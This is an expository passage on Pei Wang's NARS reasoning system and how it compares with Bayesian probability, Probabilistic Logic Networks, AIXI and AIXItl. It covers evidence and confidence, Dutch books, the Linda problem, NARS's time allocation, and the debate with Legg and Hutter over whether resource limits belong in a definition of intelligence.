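Wang treats a variant of the insurance example the same way, with "white-collar smokers" as the second class. The two predictions no longer both use Smith's sex, so NARS pools them. With three files on white-collar smokers who died early, the frequency for survival is almost exactly 0.5. A small change in how the insurer describes the second class therefore determines whether NARS averages the evidence or discards half of it.

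### Wang's objections to Bayesian learning

In the Bayesian approach, a reasoner gives every proposition a probability and learns by conditioning. On learning that $E$ is true, the reasoner replaces the old probability of $A$ with

$$P(A\mid E)=\frac{P(A\wedge E)}{P(E)}.$$

In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang summarises his 2004 article *The Limitation of Bayesianism* as arguing that Bayesianism has no general rule for revising beliefs. The argument has two parts, which he had already set out in 1993 in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*.

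One of Wang's objections to Bayesian probability is that a single probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it, which is why he gave NARS a confidence value. The insurer might give Smith a 0.5 chance of reaching 40 because it has no files, or because 500 men survived and 500 did not. In *Formalization of Evidence*, Wang (2011) makes the same objection to other methods that use one number for a degree of belief.

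The other part concerns the background knowledge that a reasoner uses to choose the prior, the probabilities held before any conditioning. This knowledge might include statistics, expert estimates and general principles. Some information that can shape the prior cannot revise it later, because conditioning accepts only yes-or-no propositions to which the prior already assigns a probability above zero. A designer who has heard of a flightless bird called Tweety can take this into account when choosing a prior for "birds can fly", even if the system has no name for Tweety. If the designer finds out a day after choosing the prior, the system cannot learn this by conditioning.

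Bayesians also have a rule for uncertain evidence, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed. If experience changes the probability of $A$ to $m$, the new probability of any other proposition $x$ is

$$P'(x)=P(x\mid A)\,m+P(x\mid\neg A)\,(1-m).$$

Wang objects that this rule replaces the old opinion about $A$ instead of combining it with the new one. Suppose the insurer gives Smith a 0.99 chance of reaching 40, based on 1,000 files, and a colleague with three files gives him a 0.5 chance. Applying the rule with $m=0.5$ would discard the evidence from the 1,000 files. Wang calls this kind of replacement "updating" and reserves "revision" for a method that weighs the two bodies of evidence.

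Another method takes the new evidence as a likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the evidence is if $A$ is true than if it is false. He also classifies this method as updating, which seems wrong because the old opinion still affects the result. If the odds on $A$ were 9 to 1 and the evidence is three times as probable if $A$ is false, the new odds are 3 to 1. The reasoner does need to know how strong the new evidence is, though.

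### Bayesian replies

The usual reply to the one-number objection is to use a probability distribution over possible survival rates. Peter Cheeseman, a defender of probability in AI, had suggested that a standard deviation could capture how much a belief might change. Wang replied in a 1993 paper that if every test gives the same result, the standard deviation of the results is zero, however many tests there were. This is true of the results, but a Bayesian can use the standard deviation of the distribution over the unknown rate. If every rate is equally likely at first, that standard deviation is 0.24 after one survivor and 0.01 after 100.

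In 2001 Wang raised other objections to probabilities of probabilities. Such probabilities seem to presuppose a true rate, but an open system has no way to determine whether the observed frequency will ever converge. A second-order probability may also need a third-order one, which starts a regress. Confidence avoids the regress because a belief with confidence $c$ will have confidence $1/(2-c)$ after another $k$ units of evidence, so the current confidence value already determines its own stability.

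Bayesians have answers to both. Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that a reasoner need not believe in a true rate. Anyone who thinks the order doesn't matter in an endless series of yes-or-no observations will bet as if there were an unknown rate with some distribution over it. The regress can also stop at the second level, because the distribution over rates determines how each new observation will change it.

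A hierarchical prior handles the John Smith case by treating the survival rates of different occupations as related, so the files on men in general affect the estimate for white-collar workers. Suppose the insurer judges that the 1,000 men count as much as four imaginary white-collar workers who all reached 40. After $n$ real white-collar workers who died early, the estimated chance that Smith survives is $4/(4+n)$. It falls gradually, to 0.57 after three files and 0.5 after four. If the insurer has files on many occupations, the differences among them help show how many imaginary workers the wider class should count for. In NARS, the number of shared properties and the value of $k$ determine the corresponding balance.

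A reasoner can also use a set of priors instead of one, which gives it a range of probabilities for each proposition. Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* includes such indeterminate probabilities among the alternatives to the standard Bayesian approach.

These replies largely answer the objection about the amount of evidence but are less successful against the objection about new ideas. Every distribution, hierarchy or set of priors covers some collection of propositions, and conditioning can't add new ones. Wang still holds this view. When Michaud (2025), in *Attempt to overcome difficulties with implicit knowledge in Bayesian updates?*, asked him about the 2004 argument and an essay on whether probability theory can model the truly unknown, he agreed with the essay. Solomonoff prediction would meet the objection for computable hypotheses, because it includes all of them from the start,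 but no machine can run it. A Bayesian program that can run must either leave some hypotheses out or have a separate method for adding them.

### The same numbers from a prior

The mathematics of the two approaches overlaps more than the dispute suggests. In terms of evidence, the expectation that NARS uses to predict is

$$e=\frac{w^++k/2}{w+k}.$$

A Bayesian gets the same number from a Beta prior. This is a distribution over an unknown rate $\theta$ with density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, and it works like $a$ imaginary successes and $b$ imaginary failures. After $w^+$ real successes in $w$ trials, the mean of the distribution is

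$$\frac{w^++a}{w+a+b}.$$

Setting $a=b=k/2$ gives the NARS formula. With $k=2$, the prior makes all rates equally likely and the result is Laplace's rule of succession. With $k=1$, the prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, and the resulting predictor also has a worst-case bound over all sequences.

Confidence has a Bayesian reading too. The expectation can be written as

$$e=c\,f+(1-c)\,\tfrac12,$$

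so $c$ is the weight that the estimate gives to the observed frequency, and the rest goes to the prior's mean of one half. Adding evidence by revision corresponds to adding the real successes and failures from two independent samples. For a single statement, then, a Bayesian with a Beta prior has the same two pieces of information as NARS and can combine them in the same way.

The interval in NARS also has a counterpart, in the theory of imprecise probability developed by the statistician Peter Walley. His imprecise beta model uses every Beta prior whose imaginary successes and failures add up to a fixed number $s$. After $m$ successes in $n$ trials, the estimates range between

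$$\frac{m}{n+s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m+s}{n+s}.$$

With $s=k$, these are the lower and upper frequencies of NAL. Walley interprets them as betting prices. After 100 black ravens, with $s=1$, his bettor would pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next raven is black, but would not sell one for less than a dollar. With no evidence, the interval runs from 0 to 1, and the bettor can decline every bet. Wang says the two theories make the same decisions wherever both apply. But his expectation is the midpoint of the interval, and he defines it for a system that must take one side of the bet.

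### Does NARS assume that order is irrelevant?

Walley derives his interval by assuming that the observations are independent and have the same unknown chance of success. Wang derives the same interval without these assumptions, because he asks only how far the frequency can move during the next $k$ units of evidence. In his Temple University lecture notes, he also emphasises that frequency and confidence involve no assumption about future evidence.

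A summary of past evidence doesn't need one. But once NARS uses the expectation to predict, it behaves as if the order of observations were irrelevant. With $k=1$, it gives the first raven a 1/2 chance of being black. After one black raven, it gives the second a 3/4 chance of being black, and after two, it gives the third a 1/6 chance of being white. Multiplying these gives "black, black, white" a probability of 1/16. "Black, white, black" has probability $\frac12\times\frac14\times\frac12$, which is also 1/16. Any two sequences with the same counts of black and white ravens are equally probable in this way, a property called exchangeability, which the urn model assumes.

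However, the rule applies only to one statement at a time. A Bayesian who uses only a Beta prior has ruled out every pattern that depends on order, and no record of ravens can change that. NARS can also learn that one white raven follows another, as in the island example. Suppose it has seen 100 black ravens and then 100 white ones, and knows with a confidence of 0.9 that the next bird is a raven. Under the later deduction rule, its timeless belief about ravens supports a prediction with a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of about 0.45. Its belief about successive ravens supports white with a confidence of just under 0.9. The two predictions share evidence, so the choice rule selects white.

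A Bayesian could do equally well with a prior that includes patterns of succession, but would have to choose that prior before seeing the first raven. NARS can build a statement of the pattern later from its experience, if it has time.

### Probabilistic Logic Networks

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a system by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues, began as an attempt to combine the attractive features of NARS with probability theory. In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, Goertzel writes that PLN was meant to resemble NARS when evidence was scarce and Bayesian statistics when it was plentiful.

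PLN also attaches two numbers to a statement. The first, strength, is an estimated probability. The second, confidence, measures how certain that estimate is, for example by how narrow a distribution over the possible probabilities is. Unlike NARS, PLN assigns probabilities to terms. The probability of "swan" is the chance that a randomly chosen object in the current context is a swan.

To deduce how many $A$s are $C$s from beliefs about an intermediate class $B$, PLN's standard formula is

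$$s_{AC}=s_{AB}\,s_{BC}+(1-s_{AB})\,\frac{s_C-s_B\,s_{BC}}{1-s_B}.$$

The first term covers the $A$s that are $B$s. The second covers the other $A$s, and assumes that they are $C$s as often as other things outside $B$ are. For induction, PLN reverses one of the premises with Bayes' theorem and then applies this formula.

Suppose the context contains 10,000 animals, of which 1,000 are birds, 10 are swans and 3,000 are swimmers. All the swans are birds, and all swim. PLN calculates that swans make up 1% of birds and treats the remaining birds like animals in general, so it estimates that about 31% of birds swim, barely more than the 30% of all animals. From the same two facts about swans, with the usual input confidence, NARS gives "birds are swimmers" a frequency of 1, a confidence of 0.45 and an expectation of 0.72.

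PLN's estimate seems more sensible if the counts are available. But unlike NARS, PLN requires an estimate of how common swimmers are, which depends on the context. For example, Goertzel notes that the term "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but less probable in cosmic physics. The independence assumption in PLN's formula can also fail badly, and Goertzel himself calls it crude. He offers an alternative that represents concepts as circles or spheres in a space of features. He also suspects that NARS relies on similar, unstated assumptions.

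To compare PLN and NARS when the term probabilities are highly uncertain, Goertzel multiplies the two numbers in each truth value. For deduction from premises ⟨0.6, 0.8⟩ and ⟨0.7, 0.9⟩, the product is 0.302 in both systems. For induction from the same values, it is 0.302 in PLN and 0.301 in NARS. The products differ more in an example of abduction, at 0.084 and 0.118.

This agreement depends on which NARS formula and parameter value are used. The exact match in deduction uses the NARS formula from 2001; under the later rule, the NARS product would be 0.127. The close match in induction uses $k=0.5$; with the usual value of 1, the NARS product would be 0.201. Goertzel himself finds that once the term probabilities are well known, the two systems reach very different conclusions, especially in induction and abduction.

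### Bets that lose whatever happens

Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities of a set of alternatives must add up to 1 if exactly one of them is true. The best-known argument for coherence concerns a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. If a reasoner's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, there is a Dutch book in which the reasoner will regard each bet as fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey mentioned this vulnerability only in passing, and philosophers have long debated what he meant to show and whether the argument works. Others have extended the argument to defend conditioning as the right way to update beliefs.

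Yudkowsky (2005) wrote in *Re: Hempel's Paradox*, a mailing-list reply to Goertzel, that probability theory has its present form because mathematicians proved that reasoners must use it to be consistent.

To avoid the simplest Dutch book, Wang chose the formula for expectation so that the values for a statement and its negation add up to 1. This does not protect against a Dutch book with three alternatives. Suppose ravens on an unexplored island are all black, all white or all grey, and NARS has no evidence about which. Its expectation for each colour is 1/2. If it had to bet at those odds, it would buy three tickets, one per colour, at 50 cents each, with each worth $1 if its colour is right. It would spend $1.50 and get back $1 whichever colour is right.

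More evidence reduces the loss, so this kind of incoherence is worst when the system has the least evidence. Suppose instead that ravens vary in colour and NARS has seen 100 black ones, each of which counted against white and grey. The three expectations then add up to about 1.005, and NARS would overpay by half a cent.

Wang acknowledges in the 2001 paper that the beliefs of NARS do not form one consistent probability distribution. Each statement has its own evidence, so it is more like a separate small distribution. The web essay *A non-equivalence between Non-Axiomatic Logic and Probability Theory* (2025) similarly contrasts probability theory, which measures the uncertainty of a belief relative to its rivals, with NAL, which gives each belief its own pair of numbers.

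Wang attributes most of these differences to insufficient knowledge and resources. Keeping all of a system's beliefs coherent takes a lot of computation. A full probability distribution over only 30 yes-or-no statements has more than a billion entries. Checking whether a list of probabilities is consistent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all large cases. A system that keeps receiving evidence would have to repeat the check each time. On this view, it makes no sense to fault NARS for failing a standard that no real system can meet in general.

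Many Bayesians would accept the premise. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *the trouble with bayes draft*, one of them describes Bayesian statistics as an account of how to reason if you were logically omniscient, rather than a method for reasoners who can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs. That leaves open how closely a limited machine should try to approach the ideal.

But limited resources don't excuse every case of incoherence. It would take almost no computation to notice that three mutually exclusive colours cannot each have a probability of 1/2. This incoherence comes from the formula, which starts every statement at 1/2 regardless of how many alternatives it has. A Bayesian would start each colour at 1/3.

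Coherence does not guarantee good judgment, however. AIXI with a dogmatic prior is coherent and still never leaves the forest. The Dutch book argument also assumes a reasoner who accepts every bet at its stated odds, even when the bets obviously add up to a loss. A system that could check its bets together before accepting them would have some protection against such losses, even if its beliefs were not all coherent.

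### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied a simple violation of coherence. In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and, as a student, was deeply concerned about discrimination and social justice. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This breaks the conjunction rule, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge by how well Linda represents each category, and she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller.

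NARS can give the same answer, because it counts shared properties as evidence. Suppose it associates four properties with bank tellers, and Linda has one of them, and it associates four others with feminists, and Linda has them all. With $k=1$, its beliefs are as follows.

| Statement | Properties shared | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda is a bank teller | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
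| Linda is a feminist bank teller | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

A combined category has fewer members than either category alone, but it has more properties, and Linda matches more of them.

*NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition* presents this kind of result as a strength. It argues that human minds evolved under the same shortages that NARS assumes, so NARS can explain judgments that traditional standards of rationality cannot. Wang's 2001 paper supplies part of the defence. Because a frequency includes evidence from properties, it is not the probability that a randomly chosen instance of one category belongs to another, so the conjunction rule would be the wrong test.

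Researchers have long debated what the human answers mean. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes many experiments on whether people make an error or just interpret the question differently from the experimenters. It also notes that the comparison takes little mental effort and no knowledge of probability theory, so an appeal to limited resources is weak here. A system that can form the category "feminist bank teller" has what it needs to see that every member of that category is a bank teller.

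The defence based on properties is better, but it makes expectation hard to justify as a betting quotient. If NARS bought a one-dollar ticket on "feminist bank teller" for 61 cents and sold one on "bank teller" for 30 cents, it would be 31 cents down. It would stay 31 cents down if Linda turned out to be a feminist bank teller, because the two payouts would cancel out, or if she were not a bank teller, because neither ticket would pay. If she were a bank teller but not a feminist, it would lose another dollar. This matters beyond betting, because *DriftScript* describes an implementation that, like ONA, still uses expectation to make decisions.

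How well Linda fits a category is a different question from whether she belongs to it. NARS can assess whether she belongs by counting only instances, as it does when Wang writes "ravens are black" as a conditional. If its evidence covered 100 women like Linda, including ten bank tellers, eight of them feminists, the frequencies for "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" would be 0.10 and 0.08, which satisfies the conjunction rule.

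## Limited time and memory, and whether they belong to the definition of intelligence

NARS rarely has time to consult all its beliefs about Linda, or about ravens, so its answers depend on which ones it happens to use. Wang considers this shortage of time and memory part of the definition of intelligence. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg argue that the definition should not include it.

### How NARS shares out its time

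Wang's *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving* describes how NARS organises its memory by concept. The concept "raven" contains all the system's beliefs about ravens, such as "ravens are black", and all its tasks about them. A task is new information to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. The belief "ravens are black" also belongs to the concept "black thing". Because the inference rules need two premises that share a term, every inference takes place inside a concept.

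NARS runs by repeating a short cycle:

1. It moves new tasks from an input buffer into the concepts that they mention.
2. It picks a concept, and then picks one task and one belief from that concept.
3. It applies whichever inference rule fits the pair.
4. It adjusts the priorities of the concept, the task and the belief, and puts them back.
5. It sends any conclusions to the buffer as new tasks. If one of them is the best answer so far to a user's question, it reports the answer.

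In the second step, the system selects items at random, with each item's chance of selection proportional to its priority, a number between 0 and 1. A task with a priority of 0.8 therefore gets about twice as many steps as one with a priority of 0.4.

Priorities also fade. A second number, durability, sets the speed. If a task has priority $u$ and durability $d$, its priority falls to $ud$ after one unit of time, $ud^2$ after two, and so on. Up to a constant factor, the total time that the task can expect is

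$$T=\int_0^\infty u\,d^{\,t}\,dt=-\frac{u}{\ln d}.$$

Suppose a user asks an urgent question with priority 0.9 and durability 0.3, and a less urgent one with priority 0.3 and durability 0.9. The urgent question gets three times as much attention at first, but after one unit of time both priorities are 0.27. In the long run the less urgent question gets nearly four times as much time, 2.85 against 0.75. The user's numbers are only starting values, because NARS reassesses priority and durability after every step. A belief that supplies a good answer gains priority, so NARS will use it more often. The question it answered loses priority but usually stays active, in case a better answer turns up. New input also raises the priority of the concepts that appear in it.

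Each store of concepts, tasks or beliefs in NARS has a fixed capacity. When one is full, a new item pushes out the item with the lowest priority. NARS can forget a belief by deleting it, or by keeping it but almost never selecting it. Unlike many programs, which free memory they no longer need, NARS has to delete items that may turn out to be useful later.

### One question, two answers

Suppose a birdwatcher asks NARS what colour Pip is and gives it no more information while it works. NARS starts with the beliefs that Pip is an island raven and that Pip hatched in the gatekeeper's nest. All its initial beliefs have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. The step numbers below are made up, and NARS spends the steps in between on other things.

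| Step | What NARS does | Result | Best answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combines "Pip is an island raven" with "island ravens are ravens" | Pip is a raven ⟨1, 0.81⟩ | none |
| 2 | Adds "ravens are black" | Pip is black ⟨1, 0.73⟩ | black |
| 40 | Combines "Pip is an island raven" with "island ravens are white" | Pip is white ⟨1, 0.81⟩ | white |
| 90 | Combines the fact about Pip's nest with "birds from that nest are white" | Pip is white ⟨1, 0.81⟩ | white |
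| 91 | Pools the two separate arguments for white | Pip is white ⟨1, 0.90⟩ | white |

NARS had all the information it needed at the start. It answered "black" first because it had often used its belief about ravens in general and rarely used the one about the island. A birdwatcher who had to leave after step 2 would have received that answer.

The result could easily have been different. If someone had just asked about the island's ravens, the belief that they are white would have had a higher priority, and "white" might have come first. If the memory had filled up before step 40, NARS might have deleted that belief, leaving only the nest as evidence that Pip is white.

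Wang says that an answer's quality, which he measures mainly by its confidence, improves as the system spends more time on it. This is true in the example, but a better-supported answer may still be less accurate. If Pip is the island's one black raven, the first answer was correct and the extra time made the answer less accurate.

NARS may also keep working on a topic after it drops the original question. While working on the question about Pip, it might derive another about what colour the birds from the gatekeeper's nest are. This second question has its own priority, so NARS can keep it after dropping the first. Wang regards this as useful because a similar question may come up again, and NARS will then answer it sooner.

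### Solving each case separately

Programmers usually write one algorithm for a type of problem, such as sorting lists, and the computer applies it to every case. *Case-by-Case Problem Solving* (Wang, 2008) contrasts this with NARS, which has no procedure for a type of problem such as answering questions about colour. NARS builds a chain of inferences for each question while working on it, and may build a different chain if the same question comes up again.

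Some conventional methods are also flexible about time. An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready and improves it the longer it runs, but it gives the same answer whenever it runs for the same time on the same problem. A randomised algorithm can give different answers, but their probabilities stay the same between runs. In NARS, neither regularity holds, because each task changes the memory that later tasks will use.

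Wang goes further and says that NARS does not solve problems by computation. He means that no fixed rule leads from a question to its answer, not that NARS can do something an ordinary computer can't. He grants that each inference step follows an algorithm, and that one could describe the system's whole life as a computation from everything it has received to everything it has reported. Somebody who copied the entire memory, the random choices and the later input could reproduce the answer about Pip exactly. The claim is therefore about what people can predict from the question alone, and in that sense it seems right.

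A user of NARS gives up three things people normally expect of a reasoning program. The first is completeness, because NARS may hold beliefs that together imply an answer but never combine them. It can solve one problem well and then fail at a very similar one.

Questions in NARS also have no fixed running time. Computer scientists normally describe how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem, but nobody can do this for NARS, because the time a question gets depends on what else the system is doing. The system may drop a question before finding any answer. Wang promises only that a hard problem will not paralyse the system, since the problem's priority will fall and the system will move on to other tasks.

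Finally, the answer can depend on the order of the input. The revision rule gives the same result whichever piece of evidence comes first, but it covers only the evidence that NARS pools, and earlier tasks affect which beliefs it pools.

Wang expects NARS to cope well as its memory grows, because each step takes roughly the same time however much it knows. But finding an answer can take many steps. Suppose a concept holds 1,000 beliefs with equal priority, and only one of them answers a question. NARS will need about 1,000 attempts on average to select it. If that belief has ten times the priority of each of the others, the average falls to about 100. So the success of a large system depends heavily on whether past experience has given the right beliefs a high priority. Wang expects performance to decline gradually as memory grows and problems get harder.

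Wang still prefers an ordinary algorithm wherever someone has a suitable one and can afford to run it.

### "Either superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they compare this with several definitions that mention limited resources, including Wang's, and call that addition "either superfluous, or wrong".

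Legg and Hutter argue against making limited resources part of the definition of intelligence. If such limits are unavoidable, every intelligent system will have them, and there is no need to include them in the definition. If they are avoidable, someone might discover a new kind of computation vastly more powerful than any we have, and it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that we don't usually judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

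They consider it a key goal of AI to find algorithms that achieve the most intelligence for a given amount of computation, but they treat efficiency as a separate question from how to define intelligence.

One problem with the argument that resource limits are superfluous is that Legg and Hutter's own measure, as they acknowledge, doesn't test how much computation an agent uses. A machine that needs a thousand years for each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves but needs only one second for each. Both machines are finite, but a time limit would distinguish them. Adding a clock to the test environments would reintroduce the time limit.

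Wang also requires more than finiteness. He points out in his 2019 article that a merely bounded system can refuse any task that is too hard for it, which AIKR rules out. The condition therefore excludes the many real machines that refuse such tasks.

The vastly more powerful computer is a more serious challenge to Wang's definition, but it could still satisfy that definition. Suppose a machine solves problems by trying every string of bits, and someone makes it a trillion times faster. It can now handle strings only about 40 bits longer in the same time. If people can still give it any problem they like, they will soon find one that is too big. The machine also can't work out what colour the next raven will be just by running faster.

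For a counterexample, Legg and Hutter need a computer with enough resources for everything it could face. Wang would say that such a machine computes, and that calling it intelligent adds nothing. But most people would probably call it intelligent, especially if it could hold a conversation and make scientific discoveries, so ordinary usage seems to favour Legg and Hutter.

The rat example is less of a problem for Wang. It counts against any definition that divides achievement by resources, because the same achievement then counts as more intelligent when it comes from a smaller brain. Wang instead defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and time, which both the rat and the human could have.

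### Wang's reply

Wang also appeals to ordinary usage. He observes that every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit, and that people don't usually think it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best one, which he says is basically what AIXI does.

Legg and Hutter would not be persuaded by this. They write that they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, as long as it performs well in many environments. The real disagreement seems to be whether intelligence is a matter of what a system achieves or of how it copes with problems it has no ready way to solve. On the first view, more resources can only help. Wang holds the second, and accepts that enough resources would make intelligence unnecessary. AI researchers often complain that people stop calling a problem "AI" as soon as a computer can solve it. Wang thinks this is fair,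 because a problem no longer needs intelligence once a known algorithm can solve it within the available time and memory.

Another of his objections to AIXI seems mistaken. He says that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not the environment, because AIXI treats the environment as a computable probability distribution. But the programs that AIXI considers take its actions as input, so those actions can change the environment's state even though the law it follows stays the same. If the agent cuts down a tree, for example, the tree can be missing from every later observation.

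A better argument concerns idealisation. In *Intelligence under restriction*, Wang agrees that every theory leaves things out, but he objects to leaving out a defining feature. He also says that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system doesn't necessarily approach an unlimited one as it gets more resources. People often defend AIXI as an ideal to measure real systems against, but such an ideal is most helpful if a good design gets closer to it as its computer improves.

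Wang is clearly right about NARS. With unlimited time and memory, NARS could combine every belief with every other and pool all its evidence, but it would still start each statement at an expectation of one half and use the same truth-value formulas. It would not become a mixture of all computable programs, weighted by length.

Even a design that copies the ideal may do badly with realistic limits on time and memory. Hutter himself gives the example of a chess program that searches the lines of play by brute force, which plays very poorly in a reasonable amount of time. A program designed for limited time may use quite different methods, such as judging a position by its features.

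Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that exact AIXI is not limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on AIXI's choices. Hutter had earlier written that an algorithm could do this. Solomonoff prediction, by contrast, is limit computable.

They also found a version that is limit computable, if the agent accepts any action whose value is within some small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best. When two actions have exactly the same value, a program that estimates both may keep switching which one it ranks higher. An agent that accepts either action avoids this problem.

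So Wang is right that more resources don't automatically bring a bounded system closer to AIXI. But some bounded system might still get close, and Hutter designed one that he hoped would.

### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length. It considers only programs of up to $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps in each cycle. These programs are policies that propose actions, not hypotheses about the environment.

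Each program also outputs an estimate of its future reward. AIXItl follows whichever program gives the highest estimate, so Hutter had to rule out overestimates. He admits a program only if there is a proof that its estimate never exceeds the program's true value, which is the expected reward according to AIXI's universal prior.

1. Before the first cycle, AIXItl generates every string of $l_P$ bits and checks which ones are proofs that some program never overrates itself. It keeps those programs and discards any that are longer than $l$ bits.
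2. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs for up to $t$ steps. If a program hasn't finished by then, its claim counts as zero.
3. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, receives an observation and a reward, and begins the next cycle.

The birdwatcher scores half a point a day in the forest and has never visited the island. With 20 days left, staying is worth 10 points and trying the island is worth about 10.12, given the weights in the earlier example. One program outputs staying, with a claimed value of 10. Another outputs going to the island, with a claimed value of 10.1. A third outputs swimming out to sea, with a claimed value of 50, but AIXItl excludes it because that claim is false and can't be proved. AIXItl goes to the island because 10.1 is the highest remaining claim. If the second program's highest provable claim were 8, AIXItl would stay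 in the forest and miss the better option.

Hutter proved that AIXItl always claims at least as much as any program that satisfies the three limits. The computing time per cycle is of the order of

$$2^{l}\cdot t.$$

The factor $2^l$ is there because AIXItl may have to run every program of up to $l$ bits. With a limit of 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, one cycle would last about 40 trillion years even if each program took only a billionth of a second. The search for proofs takes even longer. It needs of the order of $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps before the agent does anything, which is about $10^{307}$ steps for proofs of 1,000 bits. Hutter calls the factor $2^l$ unreasonably large and notes that the setup typically takes much longer than the running time that follows.

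The theorem compares the reward estimates that programs can justify, not the reward they would earn. Hutter lists several ways the two can differ. A program may act well but be unable to justify its choices in the time available. It may never overestimate its reward, yet have no short proof of this. AIXItl can also switch programs in the middle of a plan, and the new program may be unable to continue it.

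The values still depend on the universal prior, so AIXItl has the same problem with dogmatic priors as AIXI. Under the dogmatic prior that kept the birdwatcher in the forest, no program can prove that leaving is worth more than a little. Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's as all three limits grow, but he does not present this as a theorem.

### Is AIXItl short of resources in Wang's sense?

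AIXItl is certainly bounded, but it satisfies AIKR only in part.

It comes closest on openness, because it accepts any sequence of observations and no observation can contradict an axiom about the world. But its collection of programs is fixed before the first observation and never grows. Users also have to convey new tasks through observations and rewards, whereas they can give tasks to NARS directly.

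AIXItl is finite in the sense that its computing time per cycle has a fixed limit. Wang also wants a system to manage its own shortages of time and memory, which AIXItl doesn't do. Its programs can carry notes from one cycle to the next, but the design has no way to choose what to delete when the notes fill the available memory.

AIXItl does not work in real time. The designer chooses the time limit $t$ in advance, and the environment has to wait while every program runs. If a driver needs directions in half the usual time, AIXItl has no answer ready, and if the driver can wait longer, it doesn't use the extra time.

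AIXItl's resources are therefore limited but sufficient for its job, which is to run a fixed set of programs and compare their claims. Wang would probably class it with conventional algorithms, however large the job is.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes a position between Wang's and Hutter's. His standard, bounded optimality, is the most successful behaviour that the available information and computing resources allow, so it keeps the idea of a best solution within those limits. Wang considers it an advance on Herbert Simon's bounded rationality because Russell defines it formally. But Wang objects that it still relies on choosing a program from a given set, whereas NARS has to assemble its procedures from parts, under time pressure that varies unpredictably. The objection also applies to AIXItl.

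Russell's standard nevertheless raises the question of whether another program, on the same computer and with the same experience, could do better than NARS. NARS is designed to get the best results that its knowledge and resources allow, but nobody has proved that it does. Different formulas for priority and durability would make it spend its time differently, and Wang's principles don't determine which formulas are best.

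### The 2020 commentaries

In March 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), which contains commentaries on Wang's 2019 article and his response. Legg was one of the commentators.

In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), Kristinn Thórisson, who works on AERA, a learning architecture that also adopts AIKR, called Wang's definition the most important one so far. He compares a working definition to a searchlight, which should direct researchers to the central features of something they don't yet understand. The physical world is full of novelty. Even an hour's walk through a city involves too many possible interactions for anyone to work out in advance and store in a table, and any design needs time and energy to think about them.

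This is a good answer to the objection that resource limits are superfluous, because a feature that all intelligent systems share may still be worth mentioning if researchers tend to ignore it. But that is a reason to emphasise the feature in a definition meant to guide research, and Legg and Hutter wanted a definition for measuring and comparing agents.

Thórisson would change the other half of the definition, "adaptation", because the word can also describe evolution, or even sand taking the shape of a bucket. He proposes "discretionarily constrained adaptation", meaning that the system or someone else can add conditions at will, such as not breaking the dishes while washing them or finishing before noon.

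Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that coping with insufficiency is a key sign of intelligence but doubt that it is necessary. They describe two kinds of system that his definition might leave out.

A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge, and so many backup methods, that it never runs short. Their example is a bee, which can navigate by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light and a record of its own movements. They admit this is only one task, but think an expert of this kind could exist in every domain, and that we would call it intelligent.

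This is a more realistic version of Legg and Hutter's powerful computer, and it is harder to dismiss because the expert may have worked hard for its knowledge. Wang's definition partly addresses the case by describing intelligence as a capacity, which a system can have without using. The expert would count as intelligent if it could still learn when its surroundings changed. Otherwise, it would be like a birdwatcher with perfect knowledge of the forest who can't learn anything on the island. Whether to call such a system intelligent is partly a choice about words, but its inability to learn is clearly a shortcoming.

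A "Fragile Genius" does one impressive thing and copes badly with everything else. Crosby and Shevlin imagine a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get food or clothes. They add that most of us are similar, since few people could survive without their society's knowledge and technology. The composer seems a weaker objection to Wang's definition, because no one has an algorithm for writing a great symphony, so the composer is already working with insufficient knowledge. The trouble with food and clothes suggests that the composer can adapt only narrowly, and Wang allows that intelligence comes in degrees.

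Crosby and Shevlin conclude that Wang's definition should give somewhat more weight to success at complex tasks. This would bring it slightly closer to Legg and Hutter's. It would also address the problem that a system that keeps adapting but keeps failing currently meets Wang's definition.

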